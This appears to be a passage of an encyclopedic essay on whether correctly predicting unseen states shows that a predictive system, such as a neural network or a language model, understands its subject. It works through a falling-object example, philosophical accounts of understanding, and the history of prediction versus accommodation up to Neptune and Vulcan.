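# Extrapolation to unseen states as a test of understanding in predictive systems

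## The proposed test and the terms it needs

Extrapolation to unseen states is a proposed test of whether a predictive system understands its subject. A predictive system is anything that takes a description of a situation and returns a forecast, such as a weather model, a physics student, or the language model behind a chatbot. Such a system can be right because it has stored the cases it was given before or because it has captured how things work. An observer cannot tell which from familiar cases alone. The test is to ask about cases that are new to the system and see whether its answers are still right.

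Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, stated a strong form of the idea at a scientific meeting in February 2024. She said that behaving reliably and correctly in a new situation is "the core of what understanding actually means". Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reported the remark and her finding that the GPT models of the day solved letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet but usually failed when she and a colleague changed the alphabet.

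Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, made a similar proposal in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). He looks for a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the states of a domain and how they change, and that the system uses to make predictions. A system with a good world model should be able to reason in unfamiliar conditions. He gives the example of asking in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball and a stove pot on grass. Language models answer correctly, although the question was presumably not in their training data. Vafa takes this as a hint of a world model, but says the hint often doesn't hold up under closer inspection.

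### Two predictors of a fall

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment with two systems that each take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a predictor that stores pairs of questions and answers and returns the stored answer. Its entries are observations of how far an object fell in one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time since release, and g is the acceleration due to gravity near the Earth's surface, about 9.81 metres per second squared.

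On the same assessment, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on only 76%. (Chen and colleagues made these figures up for the argument.) EQUATION scores lower because its formula describes an idealised fall, without air. Air slows real objects, and a table of measurements includes that slowing, so the stored numbers can be more accurate than the formula for the times in the table.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all of these facts and still disagree. Dr Benchmark holds that understanding consists at least partly in the score, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode regards the score as indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because its inner workings capture something about the process that produced the data. A question about a time missing from the table changes their dispute, because EQUATION gives a good answer and LOOK-UP has none.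 Even someone who cares only about performance can now prefer EQUATION, if performance on new cases counts.

### States, data and shortcuts

A state is a complete description, for the purpose at hand, of a system at one moment. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in. For an object dropped from rest in a vacuum, the time since release is a complete description because it determines both the object's speed and the distance it has fallen. "Three seconds into the fall" is therefore a state, and the state space is the set of all times from zero upwards. In air, the time is not enough, because a feather and a hammer are in different states three seconds after release. A predictor that receives only the time cannot distinguish them.

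Training data are the examples from which a predictor learns. For LOOK-UP, they are the entries in its table. An unseen state is one that does not occur in the training data. If the table has entries for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, then 2.5 seconds and 10 seconds are both unseen. The feather at 3 seconds is also unseen if all the entries came from hammers.

Developers usually test a system on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. For example, an experimenter might time a thousand hammer drops lasting one to five seconds, train a predictor on nine hundred of them and test it on the other hundred. Success on this test shows that the predictor can handle more than its training examples. As Chen and colleagues point out, it need not show anything about performance on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source and had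 little or no probability under the original one. Here, ten-second drops or drops on the Moon would be out of distribution.

Interpolation is prediction for a new case that lies between cases seen in training, such as 2.5 seconds. Extrapolation is prediction for a case outside their range or kind, such as 10 seconds, and an extrapolation test scores such predictions. The boundary is clear with a single variable but not with hundreds, as Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. One group of researchers took "between" to mean inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. Above roughly a hundred dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside that shape, so nearly every prediction by a modern network would count as extrapolation. The AI researcher François Chollet prefers to measure along the lower-dimensional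 surface on which natural data tend to lie, and by that measure most of the same predictions are interpolation. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right. If so, the claim that a system extrapolates is incomplete without a stated measure, and it is unclear what the measure should be for text.

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data but relies on features that do not determine the answer in general. Mitchell describes one in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still do the task when the experimenters withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions happened to correlate with the right answers. Mitchell calls such cases "the right answer for the wrong reason" in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other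 "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture.

Held-out data do little to detect shortcuts, since an accidental link between wording and answer will usually appear in the held-out questions too. A system that uses a shortcut is also not a lookup table, because it has found a pattern that lets it describe its data more briefly than a list would. Freeborn argues that this is the wrong kind of compression. An image classifier that relies on the background of a photograph, for example, has compressed its training set without capturing what makes the object what it is. A test can therefore rule out plain storage without showing that the system understands.

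### The example with distances filled in

Chen and colleagues give no distances for their two systems, so the distances below were calculated for this report, with g at 9.81 m/s². Suppose first that there is no air and that LOOK-UP holds the correct values for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds: 4.9, 19.6, 44.1, 78.5 and 122.6 metres. The table alone has no value for 2.5 seconds, but its designer can supply one by joining neighbouring entries with straight lines, and can cover times beyond 5 seconds by extending the last line.

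At 2.5 seconds the improved table gives the midpoint of 19.6 and 44.1, which is 31.9 metres. The formula gives 30.7, so the error is 1.2 metres, or 4%. Past its last entry the table adds 44.1 metres for every second, so at 10 seconds it reaches 343 metres. The formula gives 490.5, so the table is 147 metres short, an error of 30%.

A finer table would nearly eliminate the error between entries but leave most of the error at 10 seconds. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound on the error from joining entries with straight lines, h² × max|f″| / 8, where h is the spacing between entries and f″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. For the falling object f″ is g, so the error is at most 9.81/8, or 1.2 metres, with entries one second apart, and 1.2 centimetres with entries a tenth of a second apart. Beyond 5 seconds,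 however, even an infinitely fine table can only be continued at the object's speed at 5 seconds, 49 metres per second. That gives 368 metres at 10 seconds, which is 123 metres short. More measurements between 1 and 5 seconds will not reduce this error as long as the table is continued with a straight line.

Real neural networks can fail in the same way. Many are built from units called ReLUs, whose output is flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A network of them can compute only functions made of straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside that range from 0.399 to 0.052. Outside the range, such a network continues its last slope, as the improved table does. They also trained a network of GELUs, smoother units that are standard in the transformers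 behind language models. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

The failure depends on the rule to be learned, though. A ReLU network trained on f(x) = |x|, a V made of two straight lines, extrapolates with practically no error if the training range includes the corner of the V. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a network extrapolates when it can represent the underlying rule exactly and the data are sufficient to identify that rule. Their large-error cases come from small networks with a single number as input. They accept that networks with many inputs often behave differently far from their data, drifting towards a constant answer instead of continuing along a straight line, although neither behaviour reproduces the rule.

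The formula has so far been the standard of truth, but it is no longer accurate when the object falls through air. Suppose air resistance grows with the square of the speed, and the object's terminal speed (the speed at which air resistance balances its weight) is v = 50 metres per second. The object then falls a distance d = (v²/g) × ln cosh(gt/v) in time t. LOOK-UP now holds measurements made in air at 1 to 5 seconds, and again uses straight lines between and beyond them.

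| | 2.5 s | 10 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in air | 29.5 m | 328 m | 823 m |
| EQUATION | 30.7 m | 490.5 m | 1,962 m |
| LOOK-UP with straight lines | 30.5 m | 284 m | 637 m |

Both predictors fail at long times, and the formula has the larger error. At 10 seconds, the formula is 162 metres too high and the table is 45 metres too low. The table does better only by accident, because its designer chose a straight line for lack of anything better, and air resistance happens to bend the true curve towards one.

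Few physicists would conclude that the table understands falling better than EQUATION does. They would say that EQUATION captures gravity but omits drag, and that a ten-second fall in air depends on both. Chen and colleagues similarly ask whether good predictions in a vacuum justify crediting EQUATION with some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. The score on an extrapolation test has no clear meaning unless the test specifies what the system is supposed to understand.

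### Three claims about the test

People who favour the test often run together three claims that need different support.

The boldest of them is that understanding consists in correctly predicting unseen states. Mitchell's 2024 remark, taken literally, is a claim of this kind, as is Dr Benchmark's position once the benchmark includes new cases. If this is true, then once a system's predictions have been checked, no discovery about its inner workings could overturn the verdict on whether it understands. Experiments alone cannot establish such a claim, because the dispute is over what the word "understanding" means, and philosophers have rival accounts of that. Mitchell has since spoken more cautiously. When the host of the Quanta Magazine podcast asked her in 2026 what would count as evidence that an AI system understands, she replied that she was not sure there is any single notion of real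 understanding.

A weaker claim is that extrapolation is necessary for understanding, so any system that fails on unseen states does not understand. One clear case of a system that understands but fails would refute this, and candidates are easy to find. EQUATION in air is one, for anyone who grants that the formula captures gravity. Another is Freeborn's example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could predict planetary positions over short periods by interpolating from his records. Freeborn credits Brahe with some understanding, though very little, and credits Kepler, who derived the positions from an ellipse, with more. Mitchell mentions people who could solve a problem but freeze when they have to. A defender can add the conditions that the question must concern the very thing the system understands, to the relevant degree, and that nothing must interfere with its answer. Each condition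 makes the claim more believable but harder to test.

The remaining claim is that extrapolation is evidence of understanding. This holds wherever systems that have captured how a domain works pass the test more often than systems that have not. Experiments bear directly on the claim because it depends on how often each kind of system passes and what else could produce a pass. Freeborn explains that the test is appealing because a system with a deeper grasp should sometimes succeed outside the range of its training data, while a system with only local fits will often fail there. He still treats extrapolation as a proxy for understanding that is insufficient on its own.

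The strength of the evidence depends on which unseen states the tester picks. Rocha and colleagues point out that where the true function levels off, a network whose output also levels off will stay close to it without having learned anything about that region. For example, the falling object's speed in air approaches 50 metres per second and is 49.7 after 15 seconds. A predictor that repeats "49.7" for every later time is therefore never wrong by more than 0.3 metres per second (again the author's own arithmetic). Anyone who holds that understanding consists in extrapolation must either credit that predictor with understanding or require more varied new cases.

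## What philosophical accounts of understanding imply for the test

Whether a correct prediction about an unseen state shows understanding depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues sort philosophers' rival accounts into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how distance depends on time. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do, whatever happens inside. Dr Decode and Dr Benchmark, the imaginary scientists who disagree over LOOK-UP and EQUATION, hold different kinds of account. A score on an extrapolation test could constitute understanding only if some ability-based account is right. On a model-based account, the score is indirect evidence of what is inside the system.

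A known difficulty for model-based accounts is that someone's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation even though the person keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, so a model-based account also needs the inner model to affect behaviour, which makes ability part of the account. The known difficulty for ability-based accounts is that the ability is general but every test is finite. A system can do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability, or do well because its developers optimised it for that test. So even if understanding is an ability to predict unseen states, passing any particular test is only evidence that the system has that ability.

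### Use, what-if questions and theories

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is, roughly, its use in a language. Some philosophers extend this to understanding: a person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, and they need no particular representation in the head. Nobody learns a word in every context where they will later use it, so on this view handling new cases is part of understanding, not just a sign of it. Wittgenstein also saw how hard it is to establish that someone understands. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and has passed tests on numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher tells him to go on, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, and thinks he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers fit both his rule and the teacher's. A test beyond 1,000 exposes the difference, but a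 pupil who continues correctly to 2,000 could still go wrong later.

The philosopher of science James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. On this view, someone who understands a system can tell whether and how a change in one part would affect the others. These counterfactual questions only partly overlap with questions about unseen states. For example, LOOK-UP can output how far an object would have fallen in four seconds instead of three, because both entries are in its table.

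A predictor can also extrapolate correctly while getting the causal dependence wrong. Suppose it has learned from weather records that storms follow low barometer readings, and it correctly forecasts a violent storm from a reading lower than any in those records. If it also forecasts a storm when somebody pushes the needle down by hand, it has wrongly treated the storm as depending on the reading. To sketch a causal kind of understanding, Freeborn uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, in which P(p | X = x) is the probability of p when one observes that X has the value x, and P(p | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x. On Woodward's account, predictions of the second kind come close to constituting understanding. Correct predictions about states that arise without intervention are weaker evidence, however unusual the states are.

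*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) applies the idea to artefacts and calls success on what-if questions a key indicator of understanding. These questions can concern changes in circumstances or in design, and different types of technological understanding go with different sets of questions. A cyclist might need to know how the bicycle behaves on ice, while its designer might need to know how it would behave with a longer frame. A tester can therefore choose unseen states to match the type of understanding being tested.

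The philosopher Henk de Regt developed another account of understanding with Dennis Dieks. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) set out its two criteria in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively without performing exact calculations. *Technological Understanding* (2025) explains that intelligibility depends on scientists' skills as well as on the theory. De Regt and Dieks (2005) stress in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* that it can therefore change over time.

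De Regt requires qualitative extrapolation by means of a theory. EQUATION only calculates exactly, so its success at 2.5 or 10 seconds does not meet this standard. A physicist who has forgotten the formula for falling through air may well meet it. She can reason that drag grows with speed until it balances the weight, that the object then falls equal distances in equal times, and that a feather reaches this constant speed sooner than a hammer. These are predictions about states she may never have seen. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise lists predicting how a target would behave in counterfactual scenarios among the features of intelligibility.

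It is uncertain whether a machine could satisfy De Regt's account of understanding. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which De Regt co-wrote, proposes a common way to measure understanding in people, machine-learning models and people assisted by models. "What" questions check for relevant information, "why" questions ask for an explanation, and "what if" questions ask what would happen under other conditions. An extrapolation test covers only the last kind. De Regt nevertheless told the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 225 Henk De Regt*, 2025) that he was "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding" when a machine answers such questions. The behavioural approach leaves out the theory, which is crucial to his own account, and he thinks it remains open whether AI systems have theories in any sense.

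### Explanation and compression

Stephen Grimm, one of Chen's co-authors, takes understanding to be a grasp of how things depend on one another. His view is fairly close to Woodward's, because a person who grasps a dependence can anticipate what a change would lead to. Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, ties understanding less closely to prediction. He holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. A geologist can explain why Krakatoa erupted in 1883 without being able to predict when it will next erupt, and the barometer predictor can forecast a storm without any explanation. On his view, extrapolation is evidence of understanding only where successful prediction would be difficult without the explanation.

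Some philosophical accounts of understanding are hard to apply to machines. Chen and colleagues note that many philosophers treat understanding as knowledge of explanations or dependence relations. They point out that knowledge is usually taken to require belief, and that it is controversial whether AI systems believe anything. They suggest replacing beliefs with internal representations that have similar causal or explanatory content. A tester would then have to look for those representations directly or infer them from behaviour.

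Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is compression. Roughly, someone understands a thing better if they can generate more useful information about it from a short and accurate representation. Chen and colleagues class this as a hybrid account, because it requires both a representation and the ability to do something with it. Freeborn uses a related measure, minimum description length, for his own account. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

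L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the number needed to write down whatever the hypothesis leaves out, and L(D) is the number needed to list the data without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each measured distance for the falling object takes 20 bits to store, the formula takes 500 bits to write down, and correcting the formula for air resistance and measurement error takes 8 bits per measurement. A thousand measurements then take 20,000 bits as a table and 8,500 bits as a formula with corrections. With five measurements, the table takes 100 bits and the formula with corrections takes 540, so the formula does not compress the data.

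Compression is a reason to expect success on new cases, but not a guarantee. A zip file stores a text in fewer bits but can reproduce only that text. The vacuum formula compresses measurements made in air between 1 and 5 seconds, but its prediction for 10 seconds is wrong by 162 metres. On a compression account, extrapolation is evidence of understanding when the new answers come from the same short representation as the old ones. A system that never extrapolates can also understand something if it generates useful information about its familiar range from a short representation.

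### Causal history and consciousness

Some philosophers think that understanding requires the right causal history, not just a model or an ability. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. The system has never dealt with another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. It should therefore predict Alex B. as well as it predicts Alex. Anyone who says that it understands only Alex must accept that correct predictions about an unseen person are not enough for understanding.

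The same issue divides people over language models. Some argue that these models can refer to strawberries because people who had contact with strawberries wrote the training text. Critics say that reference requires a connection through the senses and movement, or an intention to communicate. If the critics are right, a text-only model could answer every new question about strawberries correctly without referring to them.

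Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Earlier philosophers tended to dismiss the idea, but some recent ones argue that the conscious experience of imagining is essential. For example, a person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but understand this far better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The case seems stronger for understanding other people, since truly understanding someone's grief plausibly requires some experience of what grief is like. But the feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether one has, and De Regt developed his account partly in opposition to the view that understanding is just a feeling of sudden insight.

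If experience is part of understanding, the extrapolation test cannot settle whether a system understands. A philosophical "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing, would pass every test that the person passes. Chen and colleagues suggest, however, that even people sympathetic to this requirement may do better to treat experience as a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps only someone who has felt love can build an adequate internal model of love, but the understanding consists of the model. Extrapolation then remains relevant, because a system that has never felt love should lack the model and make mistakes about love in some new situation. If it never did, that would be evidence against the claim that the experience is necessary.

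### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn's account takes something from both families and leaves consciousness out. He wants a minimal notion that applies to people and machines alike, and he calls it systematic understanding. A system S understands a property p of a target T insofar as it meets four conditions:

- S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
- M tracks p systematically, without memorising it.
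- Appropriate "bridge principles" connect the terms of M with those of T.
- S can use M to derive, at least approximately, certain facts about p.

In EQUATION, p is the distance fallen and M is the formula. The bridge principles are the conventions that t stands for seconds since release and d for metres fallen. Freeborn requires the designer to fix such conventions in advance and the system to apply them automatically. Otherwise an observer could make any output correct by choosing an interpretation afterwards. The fourth condition excludes a system whose predictions only an outside investigator can extract.

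To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn proposes a stability condition:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)) for all ω in the intended domain and all π in Π.

Here ω is a situation, p̂ is the system's prediction, and Π is a family of changes π that alter only features irrelevant to p. Painting the hammer red, for example, should barely change the predicted distance. Freeborn treats this stability as necessary for not memorising. It differs from success on an extrapolation test, which often changes a relevant feature, such as the duration of the fall. A predictor that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly stable, so the condition is useful only together with a check on accuracy.

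Someone also has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Replacing the hammer with a feather should not change the prediction in a vacuum, but it should in air. Freeborn accepts that the choice depends on the tester's interests. Chen and colleagues suggest that ability-based and model-based accounts may converge in practice if evaluators must specify which features matter before they can test an ability.

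One of Freeborn's examples shows that his conditions do not require extrapolation. He trained a small network on the values of a function at 262,144 points in a cube. The function equals zero on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The surface where the network's output was zero also had exactly one hole, although no training example had a label about holes. Freeborn concludes that the network, together with the fixed procedure that extracts the surface and measures it, understands this property of the torus. The training points covered the whole cube, so the network never had to predict anything outside their range.

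He argues that deep learning systems often achieve some systematic understanding, but that it is typically fractured. They tend to have a patchwork of locally reliable rules instead of the few general principles a scientist would want. Their internal variables seldom match the natural variables of the domain, and may mix factors that are separate in the world. Some of the rules depend on regularities that exist only in the training data. A small change in the input can change which rule applies and produce very different behaviour.

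Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Networks are flexible enough to hold a patchwork, training by small improvements often finds a patchwork before anything more unified, and once the error is low, the network has little pressure to reorganise. The hypothesis describes a tendency, and he discusses networks that escape it. He leaves language models for separate treatment, because one must first ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

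If the hypothesis is right, extrapolation tests become harder to interpret. Freeborn borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, so that evidence for one doesn't support the others. When a system resembles a monstrous hypothesis, a correct answer about one unseen state is little evidence about the next, so a tester would have to sample all the patches without knowing where they are.

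### Predictors that may understand nothing

Ned Block's table-driven machine is a conversational version of LOOK-UP. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a fixed length, say one hour. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and outputs its next line. Block argued that such a machine could imitate intelligence without having any.

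Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of every sensible hour-long conversation, would not extrapolate. Within the hour no conversation is unseen for the machine, although all of them may be new to the person testing it, and after the hour it has no entry to use. The machine is therefore a counterexample to the claim that good conversation is sufficient for understanding, but not to the claim that extrapolation to unseen states is sufficient. A tester who does not know what is in the table cannot tell whether a reply was looked up or extrapolated. With ten sensible lines at each of a hundred turns, however, the table would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No physical machine could hold that table, so a real system that converses this well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, though it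 could still be using shortcuts.

John Searle's Chinese Room is harder to dismiss in this way. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. His replies are so good that people outside think he understands Chinese. If the book is a list of messages and replies, the room is Block's machine with a human operator. If it contains general rules for combining and interpreting symbols, the room can answer sentences that nobody has written before, and it extrapolates as far as the rules allow. Searle's argument works just as well here, because the man still does not know what any symbol means.

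A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Freeborn's account permits this, since the model that matters may be spread over several components. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. People who accept the first reply usually say that the memorised rules would then form a second system within him. No further prediction would settle the dispute. De Regt told Brain Inspired that Searle, in his 1984 lectures, expected great advances in computing but thought none could bridge the gap between symbols and meaning.

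Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcomes of particle physics experiments, the products of chemical reactions and the functions of proteins. By stipulation, it extrapolates to everything in those fields. It also answers many of Woodward's questions, since a scientist can describe an experiment with one condition changed and ask for the result. Krenn and colleagues say scientists would still not be satisfied, because they want to grasp how the predictions come about.

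This argument shows convincingly that scientists do not understand a reaction just because the oracle has told them its products, but it does not show that the oracle itself understands nothing. The oracle might contain an excellent theory that nobody can read, or an impossibly large table. On a purely ability-based account, it understands either way. On Strevens's account, we cannot tell until we find out whether it grasps an explanation. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues similarly called AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, a black box that did not directly provide new scientific understanding. Their standard for human understanding nevertheless involves new cases. They argue that discovering a superb battery material would not count as understanding unless chemists could use its principles in other contexts without computation.

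Ptolemaic astronomy is a historical example of a predictor with the wrong structure. In the second century Claudius Ptolemy placed the Earth near the centre of the planets' motions and had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. Astronomers used the scheme for more than a thousand years to forecast where the planets would appear. Future dates are unseen states, so the scheme did extrapolate, but only to new positions of the same planets. It got other properties wrong. Ptolemy's arrangement kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look almost full, but in 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus went through a complete set of phases. Ptolemy's model of the Moon made its distance from the Earth vary by nearly a factor of two, so its apparent width should have varied as much, and anyone could see that it didn't.

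Strevens would deny that Ptolemy understood why the planets move as they do, because Ptolemy's explanation was incorrect. De Regt allows false theories to provide understanding. Eighteenth-century chemists wrongly believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and de Regt holds that this theory gave them some understanding, though less than Lavoisier's oxygen theory did. By the same reasoning, Ptolemy's astronomy would provide some understanding too.

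Freeborn ran a small modern version of this comparison on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One network fitted the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of time. It reproduced the recorded positions and the backward loops that Ptolemy used small circles to explain, but it gave no shape for the orbit. Another version had to express its predictions through an elliptical orbit with adjustable parameters. It estimated an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096 and a period of about 687.05 days, close to the modern values of about 0.093 and 687. But this version had Kepler's main ideas built in. Krenn and colleagues warn that when machines rediscover known science, the designers know what they are looking for, and their choices may supply part of the answer. If such a system predicts new positions correctly, some of the credit belongs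 to the people who chose the ellipse.

### Understanding without correct predictions

Chaotic systems provide the clearest objection to the claim that extrapolation is necessary for understanding. The rule x → 4x(1 − x), for example, turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. Someone who knows this rule knows everything about how the system changes from step to step. But a small error in the starting value doubles at each step on average. An error of one part in ten billion therefore grows to the size of the whole range in about 33 steps, and predictions of the fortieth value are worthless. The predictions fail because the starting value is imprecise, however well the person understands the rule. This happens even when all the values lie well within a familiar range.

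The same person can predict that, from almost any starting point, about 20% of the values will fall below 0.1 in the long run, and that two sequences that begin close together will soon separate. These predictions follow from the rule and hold for starting points that nobody has tried. A defender of the test can therefore say that it should require predictions of frequencies rather than individual values.

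Idealised laws raise a different problem because they are accurate only under some conditions. Newton's mechanics is very accurate at everyday speeds. But if a rocket accelerates so that its crew constantly feel normal Earth gravity, then after one year on Earth's clocks its speed would be 103% of the speed of light according to Newton's laws and 72% according to relativity. Few people would conclude that an engineer who used only Newton's laws understood nothing about motion. Freeborn makes the point for informal understanding as well. A physicist who catches a ball has some tacit grasp of how it moves, but would probably miss if someone threw it on the Moon. He adds that even true understanding carries over to new conditions only within limits.

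A person can also understand a domain without being able to compute the answer. A physicist who has forgotten the formula for falling through air would fail a test that asked how many metres an object falls in 10 seconds. On de Regt's account, she still understands the domain because she can see the theory's consequences qualitatively. A tester who accepts that account should instead ask her which of two objects lands first.

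These replies save the claim that understanding requires some success on unseen states, but they require the tester to know in advance whether the system is chaotic, where an idealisation breaks down, or which qualitative consequences are characteristic of the theory. Testers have that knowledge in falling-body physics, but in a field that nobody understands yet, they could not tell whether a failure showed a flaw in the predictor or in the question.

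Many philosophers treat understanding as a matter of degree. On Freeborn's account, a system understands more if it compresses more of the target's stable structure and if its predictions remain stable across a wider family of changes. Brahe, Kepler and Newton then rank in increasing order of understanding, with Newton's laws covering cannonballs as well as planets. De Regt says that he came to accept degrees of understanding after writing his book on the subject, in which he had mostly treated it as something one either has or lacks. If understanding comes in degrees, the engineer who fails near the speed of light and the physicist who fails on the Moon still have some understanding, and their failures show its limits.

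One system covers more than another if it is right wherever the other is and in further cases too, but often neither range includes the other. For example, EQUATION works for a fall of any length in a vacuum, while the physicist's tacit skill works for thrown balls in air. Counting states does not settle which range is broader, since even a predictor that repeats one limiting speed for every later time covers infinitely many states. Chen and colleagues add that depth means different things in the two families. On an ability-based view, it is better or broader performance. On one model-based view, it is having more basic principles, so a model with Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. The oracle gets the highest possible grade for performance, but its grade for having basic principles is unknown.

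## What a correct prediction of an unseen state can prove

Long before anyone trained a neural network, philosophers of science argued about whether a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when a scientist built the theory to fit it. Their arguments bear on the extrapolation test because adjusting a theory to known facts is much like training a predictor on data.

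The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts William Whewell's nineteenth-century argument that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was an illusion. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and in his view the extra support comes from those grounds.

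### Evidence that nobody used

Karl Popper held that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people without the theory would have expected it to fail. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes, which he considered progressive if their successive theories predicted new facts and observers later confirmed some of them. Both used a temporal idea of novelty, in which a fact is novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed.

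Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that an observation made before a theory was proposed can support the theory as a new observation would, if the theory wasn't built to fit it. His example was a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. According to Zahar, Einstein had not used the peculiarity to construct his theory. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel, and this is the kind of novelty that matters for a trained predictor. A hammer drop timed in 1950 is as good a test as one timed tomorrow, provided that it played no part in training.

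Critics complained that use-novelty makes the standing of a theory depend on what was in the theorist's mind. John Worrall responds by asking whether the theorist needed the evidence, regardless of whether they used it. He divides a theory into a core and free parameters, which are numbers the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. If physicists calculate that wavelength from an interference pattern, the pattern supports the completed theory only if something else supports the core. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall (2014) maintains that the order in which theory and evidence appear does not matter in itself.

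EQUATION illustrates Worrall's point. Suppose its designer knows only that distance is proportional to the square of time and must find g from the five entries in LOOK-UP's table. Any one entry is enough to fix g, and the other four then test the formula, even though all five were training data. LOOK-UP needs all five entries to fill its five places, so none is left to support it. A good fit to training data can therefore be evidence for a rule with few free parameters.

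Deborah Mayo gives an even simpler example, in which someone calculates a class's average test score from a list of the scores. The calculated average was bound to fit the list, but a wrong average could not have fitted it. Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it, so the average has passed a very severe test without any new data.

Unseen cases matter more when nobody knows how the predictor reached its answers. Patrick Maher imagines one person who watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person announces all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because 99 correct calls suggest a reliable method. More correct calls make this evidence stronger. If one person in a million has such a method and everyone else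 guesses, the chance that a given caller has it is about two in a million after one correct call, about even after 20 and nearly 100% after 99.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The two people now seem about equally trustworthy, because anyone can see the pattern that the hundredth toss should continue. He thinks a correct prediction matters when it reveals a connection between the outcomes that we could not otherwise see.

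### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In Worrall's terms, Le Verrier had used the motion of Uranus to fix the hidden planet's free parameters, so that motion did not independently support his hypothesis, but Galle's sighting did.

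In 1859, Le Verrier reported a similar discrepancy for Mercury. The long axis of its orbit slowly turns, and it was turning about 38 arcseconds per century faster than he could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and the modern figure is about 43). He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet or a parameter adjusted to fit Mercury.

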